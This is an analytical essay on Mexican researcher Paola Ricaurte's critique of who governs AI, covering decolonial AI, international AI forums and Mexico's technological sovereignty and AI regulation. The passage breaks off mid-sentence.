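# Paola Ricaurte on who governs AI: the Global North, the majority world and Latin America

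## Who Paola Ricaurte is and who writes the rules for AI

Paola Ricaurte Quijano is a professor of media and digital culture at Tecnológico de Monterrey, a private university in Mexico, and a faculty associate at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. She studies artificial intelligence in terms of power, asking who builds it, who profits from it and who is harmed by it. Her central claim is that a few rich countries and companies set the agenda for AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and international agreements that apply to AI, while most of the world's people live with the results and have little say in them. She speaks partly from her experience working in activist groups since 2010 and advising some of the international bodies she criticises since 2020.

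### From digital rights to decolonial AI

In 2010 Ricaurte and others formed ContingenteMX, a Mexican collective that defended digital rights such as online privacy and later became an organisation called Enjambre Digital. The collective soon gave much of its attention to state surveillance. Ricaurte told Meisenzahl and Chen (2019), in *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Paola Ricuarte Quijano*, that in 2013 it published a report on the software the Mexican government was using against journalists, lawyers and human rights defenders. In *Sociedades de control*, Ricaurte Quijano, Nájera and Robles Maloof (2014) argued that state surveillance had become systematic and permanent, and that it called for many kinds of civil resistance.

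She discussed this period in an interview, the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 15* (2026). The government had bought spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, citing security and the war on drug trafficking. Its targets included Alejandro Calvillo, who campaigned for taxes on soft drinks, and the journalist Carmen Aristegui. Activists expected President López Obrador to end the practice when he took office in 2018, but according to Ricaurte the defence ministry went on using such software. Calvillo's case led her to ask whose interests the government was serving. She now asks states to regulate AI companies, though she has never assumed that the state can be trusted.

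Ricaurte was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center from 2018 to 2019. She went there to document the work of women in Latin American hacker and digital-security groups, which she thought was far less visible than the men's. While there, she also felt the effects of algorithmic bias herself for the first time. TecScience's *What's Reflected Online Is Not a Mirror of Who We Are in the World* presents this as a turning point in her career. With other critics of the technology industry, including Nick Couldry, Ulises Mejías and Sabelo Mhlambi, she formed a working group that looked at data and AI from the perspective of poorer countries.

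Two projects came out of those contacts. At the end of 2019 she invited Couldry and Mejías to present their book in Mexico. Talking after the event, they had the idea for Tierra Común, a network of academics, practitioners and activists who want to "decolonise" data, and the three founded it in 2020. Decolonial thinkers want to undo hierarchies that they believe survive from the colonial era, both in today's economy and in ideas about whose knowledge counts.

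The other project was the Decolonial AI Manyfesto, which Ricaurte co-chaired with Mhlambi and Jessica Fjeld from 2020 to 2021, according to her Berkman Klein Center profile. TecScience calls her its author, but the reference list of *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) credits Krishnan, Abdilla, Moon and many others, including Fjeld. The drafters want historically marginalised groups to "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures", as quoted in Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022). They do not mean separation, since they also write that "We owe each other our mutual futures", a line quoted in Zimeta's *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential* (2023). The drafters call the text a provocation and a question, so it should not be read as a legislative programme.

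In an interview with Stanford HAI, Mhlambi explains why he disagrees with the many engineers who accept that AI does harm but expect better data to fix it. He says that even a very large and precise dataset reflects society as it is, including its prejudices. And before anyone collects data, someone has already decided which problem to solve and which project to fund. If Western-trained engineers and Silicon Valley investors make those decisions, cleaner data won't change that. Ricaurte makes much the same argument, which is why she finds most talk of "bias" too narrow.

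Since 2021 she has led a feminist AI network for Latin America and the Caribbean. The network is funded from abroad and backs women-led teams that build AI tools with and for their own communities. In 2025 *TIME* put her on its TIME100 AI list, in the "Thinkers" category. Irais (2025) reports that the magazine singled out the Manyfesto, Tierra Común and her feminist research network. In 2026 she launched an observatory that monitors the effects of data centres across Latin America.

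### Four terms

Ricaurte's vocabulary carries a good deal of her argument, and a reader who takes the words as neutral labels will miss some of it.

**Majority world** means the countries where most people live, in Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere. *A Primer on AI in/from the Majority World* (Amrute, Singh and Lara Guzmán, 2022) credits the term to the Bangladeshi photographer Shahidul Alam. Ricaurte chose it over "Global South" in a 2023 talk, *AI Ethics for the majority world*. She gave maps as an example of how images rank regions, since the Mercator projection makes Africa and Latin America look much smaller than they are. She does not always use the term, and in *TIME* she spoke of the Global South. The opposite term, Global North, means the rich industrialised countries as a political group, chiefly the United States and Western Europe.

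China doesn't fit neatly into either the Global North or the majority world. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, treat it as an exception among majority-world countries, citing figures that show it holds 69.7% of AI patents, compared with 14.2% for the United States. The two terms describe colonial history and political standing better than they describe technical strength.

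**Coloniality of power** is the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term for colonial hierarchies, of peoples and of their knowledge, that outlast formal colonial rule. Ricaurte applied it to data in a 2019 article, *Data Epistemologies, The Coloniality of Power, and Resistance*, in which she argued that imposing ways of knowing centred on data is violent and denies that alternatives exist. Her plainest example, from the 2023 talk, is that in science, scholars who do not write in English "simply don't exist". Journals, rankings and hiring committees maintain this hierarchy even though no law requires English.

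The example is fair, but it is better evidence for the pattern Ricaurte describes than for colonialism as its main cause. English also owes its place in science to American research spending in the twentieth century, and German and French scholars have had to switch to it too.

**Extractivism** is the taking of resources from a place for profit made elsewhere. At a Vatican conference in 2026, which González (2026) covered, Ricaurte said that the whole life cycle of AI involves forms of extractivism, "from classic ones such as mining to new ones such as ...". Companies need minerals for their hardware and users' text, images and behaviour for their models. Mining is literally extractive, but the analogy with data is only partial, because people still have their photographs after a company has copied them, whereas a tonne of exported lithium is gone for good. The analogy does hold for the question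 of who gets paid. Ricaurte told *TIME*, in a remark that A+ Alliance's *Our fa+ir colleague is on TIME’s TIME100 AI of 2025* repeats, that "nothing has changed in the international division of labor".

**Hegemonic AI** is her name for the dominant, corporate form of the technology. In the abstract of her 2022 article *Ethics for the majority world* she describes it as a force capable of violence on a global scale, and she breaks its working into three processes:

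- *Datafication* turns life into data, which she regards as extraction and dispossession.
- *Algorithmisation* puts algorithms between people and the world, so that whoever runs the algorithms can also steer and govern.
- *Automation* hands decisions to the system, which displaces responsibility for the damage.

One of the examples she gave TecScience is software meant to prevent teenage pregnancy. Such a system needs records about girls, a model that sorts them by risk, and officials who act on the result. She thinks authorities end up using these systems to police women's bodies, and says such cases, along with predictive policing of young people, occur in countries such as Argentina and Brazil. If the system flags a girl wrongly, she may find that nobody admits to having made the decision.

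Ricaurte's concern is who sets an AI tool's purpose and who controls it, not the techniques themselves. In the same interview she praises a project in which the Yaqui people of Mexico helped develop a tool for monitoring their territory and its scarce water. Her category of "hegemonic AI" is therefore broad. It can include both a commercial chatbot and a provincial welfare agency's scoring system, and evidence against one is not automatically evidence against the other.

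### Where governments discuss AI rules

No world legislature for AI exists. Governments meet in several places with overlapping membership, and most of what they agree there is voluntary.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. They are the oldest of the main intergovernmental texts and are not legally binding. Okolo and Raji count four majority-world countries among the OECD's members (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico), and other majority-world countries, including Brazil, Argentina and Egypt, follow the principles without being members. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), whose reports are advisory, began in 2020 as a separate group of governments with expert panels. It merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024, when it had 44 member countries.

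Ricaurte has advised GPAI since 2020 as one of Mexico's experts, and she co-led its 2024 report on gender equality in AI. Most of GPAI's founding members were rich countries, and Brazil and Argentina joined only later. Mexico and India were both founding members, so TecScience is not quite right to call Mexico the only Global South member when she joined.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a far wider membership, with 194 states by Okolo and Raji's count. Its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is based on human rights. It has no legal force either, but governments have acted on it. When Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Santiago in October 2023, they adopted all ten of its principles in their own declaration, and at a second meeting in Montevideo a year later they worked on policies in line with it. Governments short of specialists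 often borrow the first draft of a law, so whoever writes a voluntary text may later shape binding laws.

Ricaurte sits on two UNESCO expert groups, AI Ethics Experts Without Borders and Women for Ethical AI. In July 2025 the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies outside China, announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

The AI summits have no fixed members. The host government draws up the guest list and steers the closing declaration. Britain held the first summit in 2023, South Korea and France followed, and India hosted the latest in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a majority-world country. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, Maricarmen Sequera Buzarquis of TEDIC, a digital-rights group in Paraguay, complains that organisers in both Paris and New Delhi kept civil society groups out of the negotiations,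 and that the declarations did not bind states. The declarations were indeed non-binding, but the complaint about access comes from an advocate whose side wanted to take part.

The newest forums are at the United Nations, where the General Assembly created two with one resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists experts from countries including Mexico, Nigeria, Senegal, Uganda and Pakistan, with two each from Germany and the United States. The panel writes an annual assessment of the evidence and presents it to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all governments and to companies, researchers and civil society groups.

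The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, warning that current safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI. The first Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later, chaired by El Salvador and Estonia, and the United Nations plans to hold the next in New York in 2027. The panel supplies evidence and the Dialogue is a place to talk, but neither can make law, so a government that dislikes what it hears can carry on as before. Ricaurte's Berkman Klein profile lists no role for her in the panel, the Dialogue or the summits.

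A binding multilateral treaty on AI exists, contrary to what Sequera Buzarquis goes on to say, though its reach is limited. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a convention on AI, human rights and democracy in May 2024, and countries outside Europe may join. The convention had sixteen signatories by July 2025, none of them from the majority world according to Okolo and Raji. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had all taken part in negotiating it, so exclusion from the drafting cannot explain why those five had not signed.

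## Who sets the AI agenda, and her case for majority-world participation

Ricaurte thinks the countries and companies that build AI also control the debate about how to govern it. She told the newspaper El País in October 2024 that very few leaders run this debate, and that they run it in their own favour, so "governments and citizens continue to be clients" (reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Paola Ricaurte, researcher*). She makes the argument at more length in an interview with a Brazilian sociologist, Aguiar's *Feminismos descoloniais e inteligência artificial* (2024).

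### From ethical principles to binding law

Her first point, made to Aguiar, is that countries that do not develop AI take little part in drafting international ethical frameworks, so the frameworks mainly reflect the outlook of industrialised countries. She names UNESCO's Recommendation and the OECD principles. She doesn't explain why countries that don't build AI have so little part in writing the rules for it, but a lack of expertise is one likely reason. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, with the United States attracting the largest share of the elite. A government that has lost its specialists can still send diplomats to drafting sessions, but they will struggle to propose better wording.

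Ricaurte next argues that companies lobby decision-makers hard for ethical principles that won't hurt a lucrative business. She also warns of a tendency to leave AI unregulated on the pretext that companies can regulate themselves. The principles have no legal force, but companies still have reason to influence their wording, because a respectable voluntary code makes that pretext easier to defend.

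In *Algorithmic assemblages of power* (2025), Ricaurte Quijano says she thinks the standard adjectives in global governance discussions, such as "responsible", "trustworthy", "fair" and "ethical", echo the stories the industry tells about its own products. In her view, companies embrace these values only as long as doing so does not interfere with making products for the market. On this account, a firm that sells hiring software will readily test whether the software treats women fairly, but is much less likely to ask whether employers should be scoring applicants by machine at all.

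The lobbying claim is plausible, but she offers little evidence for it. In that passage she cites one piece of journalism, Rodrigo Ochigame's 2019 article for The Intercept on how large technology companies used academic ethics research to avoid regulation. The article helps explain how "ethical AI" became a popular phrase, mostly in the United States, but it is not evidence of which company changed which sentence of the UNESCO or OECD text. Showing that would require comparing successive drafts with what companies submitted, which she has not done in either of these works.

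From these two steps she concludes that any ethical framework needs binding regulation behind it, with human rights and social justice at the centre. Without it, companies and governments can deploy AI systems without answering for the consequences. The law she has in mind would cover a system from design to disposal, including who funded and supplied it. Because algorithms change after deployment, auditors would have to keep checking them. People harmed by a system could get redress.

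Companies lobby over laws too, probably harder because more money is at stake, so binding law does not solve the problem in her second step. But courts can enforce even a weakened statute, whereas someone harmed by a breach of a voluntary principle has nobody to sue. Ricaurte does not expect legislators to resist companies unaided, and she calls for organised social movements to press them.

### An equality report from inside the GPAI

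Ricaurte put participation into practice in a project on gender equality and diversity for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which she led with Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The Indian organisation IT for Change worked on the project as a consultant. Its *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence* describes how it helped to design the framework for analysing a series of regional consultations and contributed to the policy recommendations.

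Mila released the results on 26 November 2024 with CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports GPAI's work. The project consulted over 200 people from more than 50 countries (Mila, 2024). That is a wide spread for an expert report, but an average of about four people per country is too few to represent a country's women, let alone all the other groups the project was meant to cover.

"Substantive equality" means equality in people's actual circumstances rather than equal treatment on paper. A university can admit women to its computer science degree on the same terms as men and still graduate very few of them. A policy of substantive equality would try to remove the causes. GPAI's *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directs its recommendations mainly to states. Moyo's *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for a session at the African School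 on Internet Governance, sorts the practical measures by aim: inclusive design, meaningful participation, transparency and accountability, prevention of harm, and access to justice. Participation is only one of these five aims, and access to justice is close to the redress that Ricaurte wants from binding law.

The report's official standing is weak. GPAI published it with a disclaimer that the opinions belong solely to its authors. According to a note in the companion volume, GPAI's *Policy Guide for Implementing Transformative AI Policy Recommendations*, the report was planned before GPAI merged with the OECD, so members of the two bodies never had to approve it. The advantage was that no government could strike out a recommendation it disliked, but no government had committed itself to anything in the report either.

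Since then the report has had some use in training and at conferences. Moyo taught it in May 2025, and the Internet Governance Forum's *Building truly inclusive AI governance practices* (2025) describes a workshop based on its recommendations at a United Nations meeting on internet policy that year. No government appears to have passed a law or adopted a policy because of it. Even Canada, home of the two institutes that released it, has been moving away from a general AI law. The law firm BLG's *Canada's new AI for All strategy* (2026) notes that the national strategy does not revive the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that had stalled in Parliament.

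Canada made its decision for reasons unrelated to the report. Two years is also a short time for this kind of document, and Latin American governments took about that long to adopt UNESCO's principles. But member states formally backed UNESCO's text from the start, while the GPAI report has never had such backing.

### One seat in eight

Ricaurte spoke at a Vatican conference on AI, held on 21 May 2026 at the Pontifical Urbaniana University, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (2026). González reports that the Dicastery for Communication, the Vatican's media department, invited eight experts, and that Ricaurte was the only one from Latin America.

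On the panel about inequality, she criticised the "extractive" model behind today's technology, which in her view concentrates power, wealth and knowledge in a few hands. She told CONECTA, her university's news site, that a handful of corporations control the whole AI value chain and that "AI governance models are not democratic". She called for strict regulation and for treating AI as a public good.

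Latin America had one seat in eight, which is more than its share of the world's population, about 8%. But the region has around two-fifths of the world's Catholics, and that may be the fairer measure for a Vatican event. The majority world also had at least one other participant, from the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa.

It is harder to see what her seat at the forum could have changed. The forum took place before the release of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, although González writes that it came afterwards. De Carvalho (2026), in *Analyzing AI's impact on media, communities and inequalities*, puts the conference a few days before publication, and the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026) dates the presentation to 25 May. This timing doesn't help the case for her influence much,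 because a pope is unlikely to rewrite an encyclical in four days.

The conference had no rules to adopt, so any effect had to come through its audience, which included staff of The New York Times and The Washington Post. An invitation like this can put mining and cheap labour on the agenda of a meeting that might otherwise have kept to deepfakes and chatbots, but it gives the speaker no power over the outcome. She would have that power only if the other participants needed her agreement, as states need each other's when they negotiate a text by consensus.

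### What membership figures can and cannot prove

The best-known figures on exclusion come from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by a United Nations expert advisory body. It examines which countries were party to seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN system. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118, most of them in the majority world, were party to none.

The first number is weak evidence because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) could have taken part in all seven. The second number is much stronger evidence. The 118 countries are about 61% of the UN's 193 members, and they were outside the OECD and G20 principles as well as the declarations of the first two AI summits. Some of these initiatives came from groups with restricted membership,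 but this supports Ricaurte's point, because much of the early rule-writing happened in such groups.

The experts counted only initiatives outside the UN, so they left out UNESCO's Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions. Almost every country belongs to UNESCO, so if they had included its Recommendation, the group of countries party to none of the initiatives would have almost disappeared. Ricaurte makes the same complaint about the UNESCO and OECD texts. It is largely right about the OECD, but for UNESCO she would need a narrower claim, for example that poorer members had a vote but lacked the staff to shape the draft. That may well be true, but membership lists can't show whether it is.

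Signing an agreement on AI is different from helping to write it. Peru follows the OECD principles without being a member of the OECD, while Mexico helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention but had not signed it a year after its adoption. Okolo and Raji propose a stricter standard, under which majority-world countries should have a significant role in starting such agreements, and an invitation to sign a finished text would not be enough.

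A better test of Ricaurte's argument is whether the text comes out differently when other people write it. The African Union, which has 55 member states, published a continental AI strategy in July 2024 after consulting dozens of experts from across Africa. As Okolo and Raji describe it, the strategy groups risks by the kind of harm they could do to African societies:

- Environmental risks include electronic waste, carbon emissions and the threat that data centres pose to water supplies.
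- System-level risks include bias, discrimination and failures of data protection.
- Structural risks include unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI.
- Risks to African values include the loss of local knowledge and cultural identity.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sorts AI systems by risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Some of the African concerns, particularly water and local knowledge, are ones Ricaurte says the industrialised countries neglect, so authorship does seem to have affected which concerns were raised here.

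When majority-world governments write their own AI guidance, it does not always differ much from the Global North's. ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, released a guide in February 2024 whose seven principles closely resemble the OECD's and whose risk tiers are similar to those in the European law. Perhaps the ten governments wanted rules that foreign companies would recognise, or perhaps they agreed with the OECD. Ricaurte could reply that coloniality of knowledge predicts this result, but that reply would make her claim very hard to disprove.

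### China, Europe and the United Nations

Ricaurte's account is more complicated than a division between North and South, which China does not fit easily. In the Aguiar interview she blames industrialised countries in general, but in her 2025 article she singles out the United States. She argues that European regulation and Chinese innovation and trade are both "limited in their capacity to change the current balance of forces", which implies that there is one dominant power.

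That accounts for China better than the simple picture does, but it may overstate US influence. Okolo and Raji find that companies in both the United States and China set de facto standards that other countries have to work with, and they name Baidu alongside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. China has also issued an AI safety framework as part of its global governance initiative. European law spreads through the "Brussels effect", in which other countries and companies adopt EU rules. A government in Paraguay or Senegal seems to face several rule-makers and to have little influence over any of them. This changes Ricaurte's account of who dominates, but most majority-world countries are still outsiders in it.

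The Brussels effect also creates a tension between Ricaurte's demand for binding law and her demand that countries like Mexico help write the rules. The quickest way for a small state to get a binding law is to copy the European one, which it had no part in writing. Critics cited by Okolo and Raji worry that copied rules won't suit local norms or the local economy, and that poorer states will be unable to enforce them. Ricaurte's preferred solution is for Latin American countries to pool their efforts as a region.

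The new United Nations process is the development hardest to reconcile with the claim of exclusion. Every government can attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and El Salvador co-chaired the first one. Civil society groups were close enough to the discussions to publish a joint summary, CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI*, which lists a Global South Alliance and a Global Digital Justice Forum among its authors.

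A defender of Ricaurte could answer that the UN lets everyone in because the Dialogue cannot make law. But that reasoning would make her argument impossible to disprove, because any open forum could be dismissed as unimportant. A fairer test would be whether positions that majority-world governments argue for at the Dialogue later appear in binding rules. The Dialogue has met only once, so it is too early to know.

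### Advising the bodies she criticises

Besides advising GPAI and UNESCO, Ricaurte has worked on UNESCO's 2024 study of AI and gender and on a forthcoming UNESCO report about AI and inequality, according to her Berkman Klein Center profile. She therefore contributes to the work of organisations whose ethical frameworks, in her view, serve corporate interests.

Her taking part in these organisations doesn't contradict her criticism of them. "Captured" is a stronger word than she uses in the interview, where she talks of limited participation and heavy lobbying. If companies do take part in arguments over wording, critics who stay away leave the wording to them. The more serious worry is that her presence may have made GPAI look more inclusive than it was. GPAI could point to a report on equality with a Mexican co-leader and contributors from 50 countries, although none of its member governments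 had agreed to anything in it.

She doesn't answer this charge directly in the interview, but her strategy there implies an answer. She tells Aguiar that people have to act at the global, regional or national, and local levels at the same time. Expert advice is then only one of several channels, and she also puts pressure on institutions from outside. In February 2025 she and Nick Couldry, both members of the Non-Aligned Tech Movement, signed a letter calling for more inclusive and democratic digital governance, which the Society for Social Studies of Science published. The movement's name recalls the Cold War movement of states that refused to join either the American or the Soviet bloc. Signing letters doesn't remove the risk that she lends respectability to a weak institution, but it makes her harder to dismiss as co-opted.

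Ricaurte's work is meant to reduce dependence on the Global North, but some of its funding comes from there. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public funder, supports the second phase of her feminist AI network, which will award $500,000 in grants over two years. The philanthropic organisation Luminate backs her data-centre observatory. Nothing suggests that either funder dictates her conclusions, but the Canadian funding could end if Canada's priorities change. Okolo and Raji urge majority-world governments to set up their own funds for research and for travel to negotiations.

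It is also unclear whom she represents. No electorate chose her, and a professor with a Harvard affiliation is not a typical Latin American. She recognises the general problem. In the interview she insists on looking at inequality within countries as well as between them, and she notes that Indigenous peoples often see the world in ways that clash with the outlook of Latin American states. By that reasoning, giving Mexico or Ricaurte a seat does not automatically give the Yaqui one. Consultations like GPAI's include more people, but the organisers still choose whom to ask.

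## Technological sovereignty and regulation in Latin America

Ricaurte wants Latin American states to impose binding laws on AI companies, but a state whose own offices run on those companies' servers is in a weak position to do so. She therefore links regulation to technological sovereignty, which she described in her April 2026 interview with the Institute of Network Cultures as the capacity of states to decide their technological path at all levels. This includes data sovereignty, or control over how data is collected, stored and used.

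Ricaurte believes that only two countries, presumably the United States and China, control the whole chain of technological production. Europe regulates but still depends on American technology, and in Latin America she sees signs of sovereignty only in Brazil and, to a degree, Mexico. Strictly speaking, neither the United States nor China controls the whole chain. American companies design the most advanced chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them with Dutch machines, and export controls limit which ones China can buy. A more useful question for a country like Mexico is what would happen if a foreign supplier raised its prices or withdrew, and the answer varies by layer of technology.

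### Mexico's technology, layer by layer

Mexico is strongest in assembling hardware. López Martínez (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial*, puts its exports of computer servers at $82.9 billion for the first half of 2026, and the US share over the year to June at 93.9%. Ricaurte counts assembly among the low-value stages that fall to Latin America, along with mining and the supply of data and labour. The export figure can't be used to test her claim, because it includes the price of imported chips. The US share shows how exposed Mexico is to a single customer, though American companies would also struggle to replace Mexican factories quickly.

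The next layer is computing power. The Mexican government's main project here is Coatlicue, a supercomputer named after an Aztec goddess, which President Claudia Sheinbaum presented in November 2025. It has a budget of 6 billion pesos (about $325 million) for some 14,000 GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, according to Riviera Maya News' *Mexico unveils Coatlicue, Latin America's most powerful supercomputer*. Its planned speed is 314 petaflops, or 314 million billion operations a second. Mexico's largest current machine reaches two petaflops, according to Vazquez (2026) in *Coatlicue ya tiene casa*.

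The Coatlicue supercomputer has not been built yet. Work was due to start in August 2026 and take two years, according to Radio Red's *Arranca proyecto de la supercomputadora “Coatlicue”* (2026). In early October, officials were still studying the soil and applying for permits at the site in Zacatenco, in the north of Mexico City, so the machine is unlikely to run before late 2028.

The Mexican government called the Coatlicue supercomputer "100% Mexican" in *México avanza en la construcción de la Supercomputadora más grande* (2025), published by Secihti, the science ministry. That may be true of its ownership and location. But the Barcelona Supercomputing Center is helping with the project and has an advisory seat on its technical committee, according to Secihti's *Instalación del Comité de Supercomputadora Coatlicue impulsa soberanía tecnológica* (2026). Mexico also makes no advanced GPUs,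 and two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, dominate the world market. Ricaurte's description of such projects as "still anchored to the technological stack of the United States" is therefore fair.

The dependence is milder than it sounds, because a government that has bought a machine can keep using it after a quarrel with the seller, at least until it needs spare parts or new software. Coatlicue would also give public universities computing time they now have to find elsewhere. But it would not give Mexico as much computing power as the leading AI companies have, since xAI's data centre in Memphis already had around 200,000 GPUs in 2025.

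Cloud services create a tighter dependence, because the customer owns none of the infrastructure and the provider can change the terms. Amazon opened a group of data centres in the state of Querétaro in January 2025 and said it would invest more than $5 billion in Mexico over 15 years. Ricaurte says she has photographs from an Amazon conference at which the company presented its services as a route to technological sovereignty. Amazon can offer data residency, meaning that the files stay in Mexico. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data are stored. A Mexican ministry that rents space in Querétaro therefore gets faster service and some protection under Mexican law, but not exclusive control of its data.

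Data centres also burden the places where they are built. In a conversation quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Global fight against technocolonialism* (2026), Ricaurte said that the technology companies in Mexico are "completely opaque" about their water and energy use. She also said that the government had made free land available to them without asking for environmental impact assessments. Indigenous peoples and activists in Querétaro, a dry state, are resisting the centres.

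Ricaurte's remark about water is a complaint about secrecy, not evidence of heavy use, since she says citizens don't know the amounts. Her claims about land and assessments are easier to check because contracts and permits leave written records. Her Latin America Data Center Observatory could do this, but it would need each site's water and electricity readings, land contract and environmental file. It would also need a comparison with other local users, because a data centre that takes less water than a nearby farm may still be a problem in a town whose wells are failing.

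Brazil offers a more encouraging case higher up the stack. Its central bank launched Pix, a free instant payment system, in 2020, and Ricaurte calls it "a very intelligent movement". Brazil took control of one layer that matters to almost every household by setting the system's rules and running its core, without first having to make its own chips. It still came under American pressure in July 2025, when the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazilian trade practices that covered electronic payments.

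### The Chapultepec Principles and the missing law

Mexico's main official text on AI ethics is the Chapultepec Principles (Secihti, *Principios de Chapultepec*, 2026), which the science ministry and the government's digital agency presented on 29 January 2026. Some of the ten principles resemble Ricaurte's positions. They require a responsible human behind every decision that AI supports, and they say public infrastructure should strengthen the country's ability to decide on strategic technology for itself. The third is the boldest: "If a decision cannot be explained, it should not be automated." If officials applied it literally, they could not let most modern machine-learning systems decide who gets a benefit, because even the developers usually cannot fully explain an individual result.

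But the declaration is voluntary. The text describes its own adoption as "guiding in nature", and the science minister called it a roadmap at the launch, according to Secihti's *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas para el uso y desarrollo* (2026). The sixth principle calls for an assessment of social, territorial and environmental effects, but only for AI systems in public policies and programmes, so it doesn't cover a private company building a data centre in Querétaro.

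Ricaurte complained in April that Mexico had no specific regulation for AI, and in December it still has none. Ruiz Ruiz, a senator from the governing party, Morena, proposed a national AI law in February in *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). In September, Salazar (2026), in *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)*, discussed a national plan that takes up the Chapultepec Principles. By mid-November Congress wanted to regulate before the end of the year, and López-Portillo (2026), in *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?*, warned that a rushed law could do as much harm as having no rules. On 3 December Sheinbaum announced that forums with specialists and legislators would begin in 2027 (El Imparcial, *Sheinbaum anuncia foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México durante 2027*, 2026). Periódico Zócalo described this as a postponement in its headline, *Aplaza Sheinbaum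 a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026).

The delay could help her if the forums are open to the groups she wants to hear from. The Berkman Klein Center's *Paola Ricaurte Quijano* lists a *Recommendation for a Human Rights–Centered AI Policy in Mexico* among her key policy contributions, so she already has a proposal to bring. Starting from human rights has a practical advantage in Mexico, because someone harmed by a government algorithm may already have a remedy. The constitution obliges every public authority to protect human rights, and a person can ask a federal court for an *amparo*, an order that stops an authority from violating them. The *amparo* works much less well against private companies, so a new law would make the biggest difference there.

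### A register in Mexican hands

The dispute over Mexico's biometric identity register shows why Ricaurte thinks national control is not enough. In July 2025 Congress turned the CURP, the population code that every resident has, into an identity document with a photograph and fingerprints. The government argued mainly that this would help find missing people, of whom Mexico has more than 100,000. That is a serious reason, and families of the missing have long complained that the authorities fail to match the records they hold.

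Ricaurte fears surveillance and leaks. The electoral register already has the most complete data on citizens, but the government has no access to it, which civil society groups regarded as a victory for privacy. She thinks the government is using the new register to recreate the data it could not obtain. She also says that public servers have minimal security and that no one faced consequences for past leaks. Stolen fingerprints are a lasting problem because citizens cannot change them as they would a password. When she spoke in April, the government was about to make biometric identification compulsory, and some organisations were seeking *amparos* against it.

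Moving the register to Mexican-owned servers would increase the state's data sovereignty but leave citizens as exposed as before, in a country whose governments have used spyware against journalists. In *Algorithmic governmentality in Latin America* (2024), Ricaurte, Edgar Gómez-Cruz and Ignacio Siles had already discussed governments' use of algorithms in terms of both neocolonial soft power from abroad and authoritarianism at home. A law that restrained only foreign companies would not address the authoritarianism.

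### Oaxaca's telephone networks

Ricaurte also has difficulty with the word "sovereignty" because it originally meant a ruler's power to impose authority on a territory. Mexico's Indigenous peoples claim self-determination on land that the state also claims, and she says many of their members do not think of themselves as Mexican. A national technology programme can therefore end the country's dependence on Amazon and still seem like an imposition to them.

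Her example is the southern state of Oaxaca, where Indigenous communities run their own mobile telephone and internet services. The Zapotec town of Villa Talea de Castro started a network in 2013, after commercial operators showed no interest in serving it. A small base station connects the phones, free software routes calls within the town, and calls to other places go over the internet. The community sets the price and decides how to use the income.

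The conflict with the state is over the airwaves. Under the constitution the radio spectrum belongs to the nation, so a town needs a federal licence to run a telephone network on its own land. Ricaurte says that activists hoped the 2014 telecommunications reform would support such projects, but that it still favoured companies, and that the 2025 law changed little. She is a bit hard on the 2014 law, which created a type of licence for Indigenous social use that a group of Oaxacan communities obtained in 2016. But communities with a licence still need money for towers and technicians, and she is right that the networks have remained a niche.

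The Chapultepec Principles treat Indigenous people mainly as a source of cultural material. The ninth calls for collections of Indigenous-language text and speech to feed AI systems, and the tenth declares data a public good. Neither gives a community the right to refuse, or to decide who may use recordings of its elders. To a Zapotec speaker, this could look much like the extraction that Ricaurte condemns, carried out by a Mexican ministry instead of an American company. Secihti also names no Indigenous or community organisation among the members or advisers of Coatlicue's technical committee. The members come from government agencies, public research centres and universities, and the advisers include the navy and the tax authority.

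Ricaurte calls the problem "very difficult to solve" and offers no formula for it. She says less about the limits of community control. A town can run a base station but not a chip factory. And some Oaxacan towns under customary law have kept women out of their assemblies, so her feminism and her support for self-government will sometimes conflict.

### What her rules would require

Ricaurte's demands for binding law are easier to judge when applied to one system. Mexican officials want to use Coatlicue to scan 41 billion invoices for companies that sell fake receipts to tax evaders. If such a system wrongly flagged only one invoice in a million, it would still produce 41,000 false alarms. These can be costly, because the Mexican tax authority can suspend a firm's ability to issue invoices, and a bakery that can't invoice its customers may not survive for long. Her law would work roughly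 as follows:

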